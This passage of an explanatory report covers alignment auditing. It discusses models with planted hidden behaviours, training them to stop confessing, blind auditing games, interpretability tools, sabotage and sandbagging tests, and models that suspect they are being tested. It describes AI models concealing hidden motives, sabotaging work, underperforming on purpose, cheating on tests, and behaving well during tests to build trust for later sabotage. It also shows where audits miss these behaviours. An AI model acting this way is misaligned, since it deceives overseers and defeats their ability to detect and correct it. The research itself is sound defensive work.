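Having a language model compare answers from before and after training suits outside auditors who can't see a model's internals, and it works well for changes people can recognise, such as tone, length or advice. An autoencoder that reads the answers is better for details of wording and formatting. Comparing internals takes more work, but it can detect a change before it affects the answers, as happened with the toxic persona latent, and it gives auditors something to suppress to test a cause. A team with access to both models could compare their answers first, then have reviewers check only the latents that changed when the answers didn't.

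## Testing the audit on models with planted behaviours

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found most dangerous mechanisms. Nobody can measure an audit's detection rate on an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditors find it.

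### How researchers plant a behaviour

*AuditBench* is a collection of 56 models with planted behaviours, made in the usual way. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version invents citations about AI safety, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

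Each behaviour was planted in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

According to the shorter account of *AuditBench* on Anthropic's blog, before any training against it, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9 percent of test prompts and those trained on documents on about 51 percent. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder one showed them answers with the confession edited out, and the stricter one also penalised the original confessions. After the stricter training, confession rates fell to about 1 and 2 percent. The 56 models cover every combination of fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of suppressing confessions.

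### The blind auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had already tested human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model was the variant of Claude described earlier that added a rhyme about its own poem and put chocolate in soup. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explain that it was first trained on invented documents about a University of Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases while concealing why.

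The chocolate is only a symptom. To win the game, auditors had to discover the motive behind all the odd behaviours, which was to please the reward model. Four teams tried without knowing how the model had been trained, and three succeeded. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 percent. The same people can't repeat the test because they now know the answer.

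To get more attempts, Anthropic replaced the people with AI investigators. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that could talk to the model, inspect its internals and search its training data by meaning. It won 13 percent of the time. It tended to stick to its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the rate to 42 percent. They had used this game while developing the agent, so both figures may overstate how often it would win with an unfamiliar model.

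Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were important for winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained without those documents. They suggest that the first autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. An outside auditor without that data could neither search it nor train such an autoencoder.

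### Thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench let researchers compare tools on many models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers tried each of 13 sets of tools 16 times on every model, for more than 11,000 audits in all.

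Three of the tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling has the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue plain text outside any chat. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

| Tools in addition to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
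|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in some cases. For a model that criticised AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder, whose latents pointed to AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about activations) and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

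How the researchers trained a model affected the results as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits on models trained on documents with the milder training against confessions. On models trained on conversations with the stricter training, it succeeded in 22.2 percent, and it did worse with nine of the 12 added tools than with chat alone. Scaffolded text completion did best on the document-trained models, reaching 86.6 percent on the easier ones, probably because continuing plain text resembles how they learned the behaviour. Its overall score of 58 percent is therefore partly due to half of the models being trained on documents.

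The scoring was also generous. It did not penalise the investigator for its nine wrong guesses, and every model had a planted behaviour, so the investigator could never raise a false alarm about a model without one.

### Why good evidence may not help

The researchers also tested the tools without the investigator, by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but hardly helped the investigator. AuditBench calls this difference the "tool-to-agent gap".

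One reason is that the investigator didn't use the tools enough. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffolded versions did much better because they didn't leave the choice of prompts to the investigator.

Noisy tools also distracted the investigator from better leads. Models steered towards honesty often output false confessions, which the investigator followed up. When it had Petri's transcripts to read, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these audits tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

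The investigator sometimes failed to form the right hypothesis even with the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the expected test results. The autoencoder showed closely related latents, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Someone who reads a correct entry in an inventory may likewise not find the fault, so in the earlier calculations reviewers would recognise a smaller share of dangerous entries than the accuracy of the labels suggests.

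AI agents may be better at finding autoencoder latents that respond to a concept than at finding ones that steer the model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested how well agents find the latent that best matches a concept. The best agents scored 92.91 on choosing latents that respond selectively to the concept, close to an expert's 98.92. On steering the model with their chosen latents, they scored only 31.47, against the expert's 57.75. Auditors could therefore have an agent do a first search through a long list, but they should check its claims about what a latent does.

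### Reading descriptions instead of latents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the game about pleasing reward models to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Their investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the one in AuditBench, chosen because it lacked knowledge of the original game. To avoid the problem with the earlier autoencoder, they trained both the natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder only on general text.

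In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators without access to the training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 percent of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

In a typical success, the investigator got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of its activations, some of which identified the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. A reviewer could have interpreted all of those latents correctly without learning why the model behaved this way. By contrast, the new tool helped explain odd behaviours but didn't significantly increase the number found.

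The tool worked only on a suitable layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have had no obvious reason to prefer the earlier layer. The tool also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

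Access to training data changed the results again. Investigators that could search only the data from the first stage of training often found the invented Oxford study almost immediately, and the descriptions didn't help them further. Those that could search all the data did worse because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly looked there.

The success rate of 12 to 15 percent is lower than the 35.5 percent that AuditBench reports for chat alone, but the tasks were very different. AuditBench counted a success if any of ten guesses named the behaviour, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary answers. The game required a single hidden cause. It is fairer to compare each tool with its own baseline. The descriptions at least quadrupled the success rate in the game, while scaffolded text completion multiplied AuditBench's by 1.6.

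The investigators also used the internal tools differently. In AuditBench, the tools mostly ran on the same 50 general prompts for every model, so they could miss a behaviour that none of those prompts brought out. In the game, the investigator could first provoke an odd answer and then read the activations behind it. AuditBench's weak results for internal tools may therefore be partly due to its fixed prompts. The older agent's 13 percent success rate isn't directly comparable either, because that agent used a different investigator and could search the training data.

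*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects to how researchers train these tools, because an accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activation, not that it is true. The game partly answers this objection because researchers know what they planted and can recognise a true description. Auditors of an ordinary model don't have that knowledge, so they would still need to confirm a suspicion some other way, for example by changing the prompt or finding the data that caused the fault.

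### Audits that include innocent models

A realistic test also has to measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested an auditor at Anthropic on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two that were not. An AI agent had already produced about 2,100 test transcripts, with scores and summaries. The auditor classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each of the other two.

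On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts, many showing other kinds of bad behaviour. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This strongly supports having people read a shortlist as well as the summary, although these saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

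The task is much harder when someone tries to mislead the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models: two that deliberately underperformed on capability tests and three innocent ones with odd but harmless habits. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and accusing all three innocent ones. After another 80 hours, when they could also train the models further, they classified two correctly, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

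The auditors did not use sparse autoencoders in that game. Taylor and colleagues tried them afterwards and saw some promise, but found no strong evidence that they would have changed the result. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a reliable error rate. Still, the auditors would probably have seemed more successful if every model had contained a planted behaviour, because they could not have flagged a model wrongly.

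### What several audits add

If one audit finds a fault with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent audits finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to some of the rates above.

| Source of the rate | One audit | Five audits | Ten audits | Audits needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first investigator | 13% | 50% | 75% | 22 |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools | 22.2% | 72% | 92% | 12 |
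| AuditBench, chat alone | 35.5% | 89% | 99% | 7 |
| AuditBench, best tool | 58% | 99% | more than 99% | 4 |

These figures are too optimistic because audits are rarely independent. Anthropic's combined investigator won 42 percent of the time, about what the formula gives for four audits. It combined ten reports, according to reading-group notes by Boyer (2025), and the formula gives 75 percent for ten audits. The agent that combined the reports might have overlooked a correct one, which could explain part of the shortfall. But copies of the same investigator also tend to start from the same assumptions, as they did when they searched the wrong part of the training data.

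An average success rate can hide such blind spots. Using only chat, AuditBench's investigator found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a planted tendency to defer to users who were wrong in only 17 of 64. Suppose an audit has a 70 percent chance of finding each fault in one half of the faults and a 1 percent chance for each fault in the other half. The average is again 35.5 percent, but ten audits would find only about 55 percent of the faults, compared with 99 percent if every fault had a 35.5 percent chance of being found. Finding 95 percent would take 230 audits instead of seven.

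Changing the method can help more than repeating it. Petri's transcripts lowered the overall success rate, but the investigator found the deferential behaviour in 41 of the 64 audits that used them. None of the tools that examine the model's internals helped reveal the bias towards Anthropic's researchers. Scaffolded user sampling revealed it in 15 of 16 audits on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the sampled messages came from users who said they worked at Anthropic. A team with time for ten audits should therefore divide them among several tools and, if possible, several investigators.

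More audits also produce more false alarms. If each audit has a 10 percent chance of reporting a planted behaviour in a model that has none, ten independent audits have a 65 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If ten investigators make ten guesses each, people could have 100 guesses to check. At three hours each, the time assumed earlier for an attribution graph, that would take 300 hours.

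It is also hard to plant enough faults to prove that an audit is reliable. An all-clear requires a search that finds dangerous concepts at least 95 times out of 100. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a team would have to find every one of 59 independently chosen planted faults. Finding all 14 of AuditBench's behaviours would establish a detection rate of only about 81 percent, and only for similar faults.

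### From planted faults to natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than accidental faults. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject can leave clear traces in its activations, even when it processes unrelated text. An accidental fault may come from a few examples scattered through a huge training set, or from no particular examples at all.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects an audit's results. They planted three harmless habits in small models, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still found the habit far more easily in some models than in others.

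On average, the oracles identified the habit 41.1 percent of the time, but this fell to 16.3 percent for models that had learned it only by imitating the answers of another model with the habit. The most realistic method, which worked the habit into part of the model's original training, also tended to make it hard to find. Szablewski and colleagues got so little valid signal from sparse autoencoders that they left the autoencoders out of the main comparison. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones, but the experiment shows that equally visible habits can differ greatly in how hard they are to find inside a model.

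The best published results for dictionaries come from models with narrow planted behaviours. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers added small sets of weights that made models, for example, promote a fictional dessert brand. They trained a dictionary on the part of the activations that latents from reference models couldn't explain. In all six runs, a latent for the planted behaviour ranked first. However, the ranking relied on comparing text that showed the behaviour with text that didn't, so an auditor would already need to know when the behaviour appears.

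Planting a behaviour can also make a test too hard. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that many test models had become worse at ordinary conversation or wrote unnatural reasoning. The researchers also used the logit lens, which translates activations into likely next words, to examine 19 of the models with harmless habits. The lens revealed the habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A damaged test model could therefore make a useful tool look worse than it is. Since training can push the results in either direction, lowering every detection rate by a fixed amount wouldn't reliably allow for natural faults.

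Developers could get more relevant figures by planting faults in copies of the model they plan to release. They would have to use several training methods, include some copies without planted faults, and check that the training hadn't damaged the rest in other ways. The detection rate for the method whose faults are hardest to find would be a more cautious guide than the average, but even that rate could overstate how well the audit finds faults that arise naturally.

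### Models that suspect a test

Most planted behaviours appear whenever the right situation arises, including during an audit, but a model that recognised audits could behave well until they ended. In the study by Treutlein and colleagues, someone demanded that one of the saboteurs carry out an unauthorised release of another AI model. The saboteur reasoned that this might be a test and that refusing would build trust for later sabotage, and then refused. The auditors could read this reasoning, but a model might not write it down.

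Anthropic reports that recent Claude models increasingly suspect that the company's simulated scenarios are safety tests, and sometimes say so in their reasoning. Models may also suspect a test without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, descriptions of its activations showed signs of suspicion 16 percent of the time, though Claude never mentioned any. The figure was 26 percent on a common programming benchmark and less than 1 percent in real conversations. The researchers counted an answer as showing suspicion if the description of at least one of 50 tokens did.

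To check these signs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote prompts to be more realistic, which made the signs less common, and steered the model towards awareness of being tested, which made them more common. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way, even if the model held no belief about being tested. The percentages also aren't calibrated. On a test involving blackmail, the descriptions showed fewer signs of suspicion than the model's own words, apparently because 50 tokens are only a small part of a long answer.

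Whether this is really a belief may not matter for an audit. If a model behaves better whenever a prompt looks artificial, auditors who only talk to it will think it safer than it is. Tools that read or change the model's internals could then be more useful than AuditBench suggests. They were in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing the model's internal signs of a test brought out misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues propose training saboteur models that recognise tests and hide their sabotage during them, which would show whether auditors can find such a model before its release.
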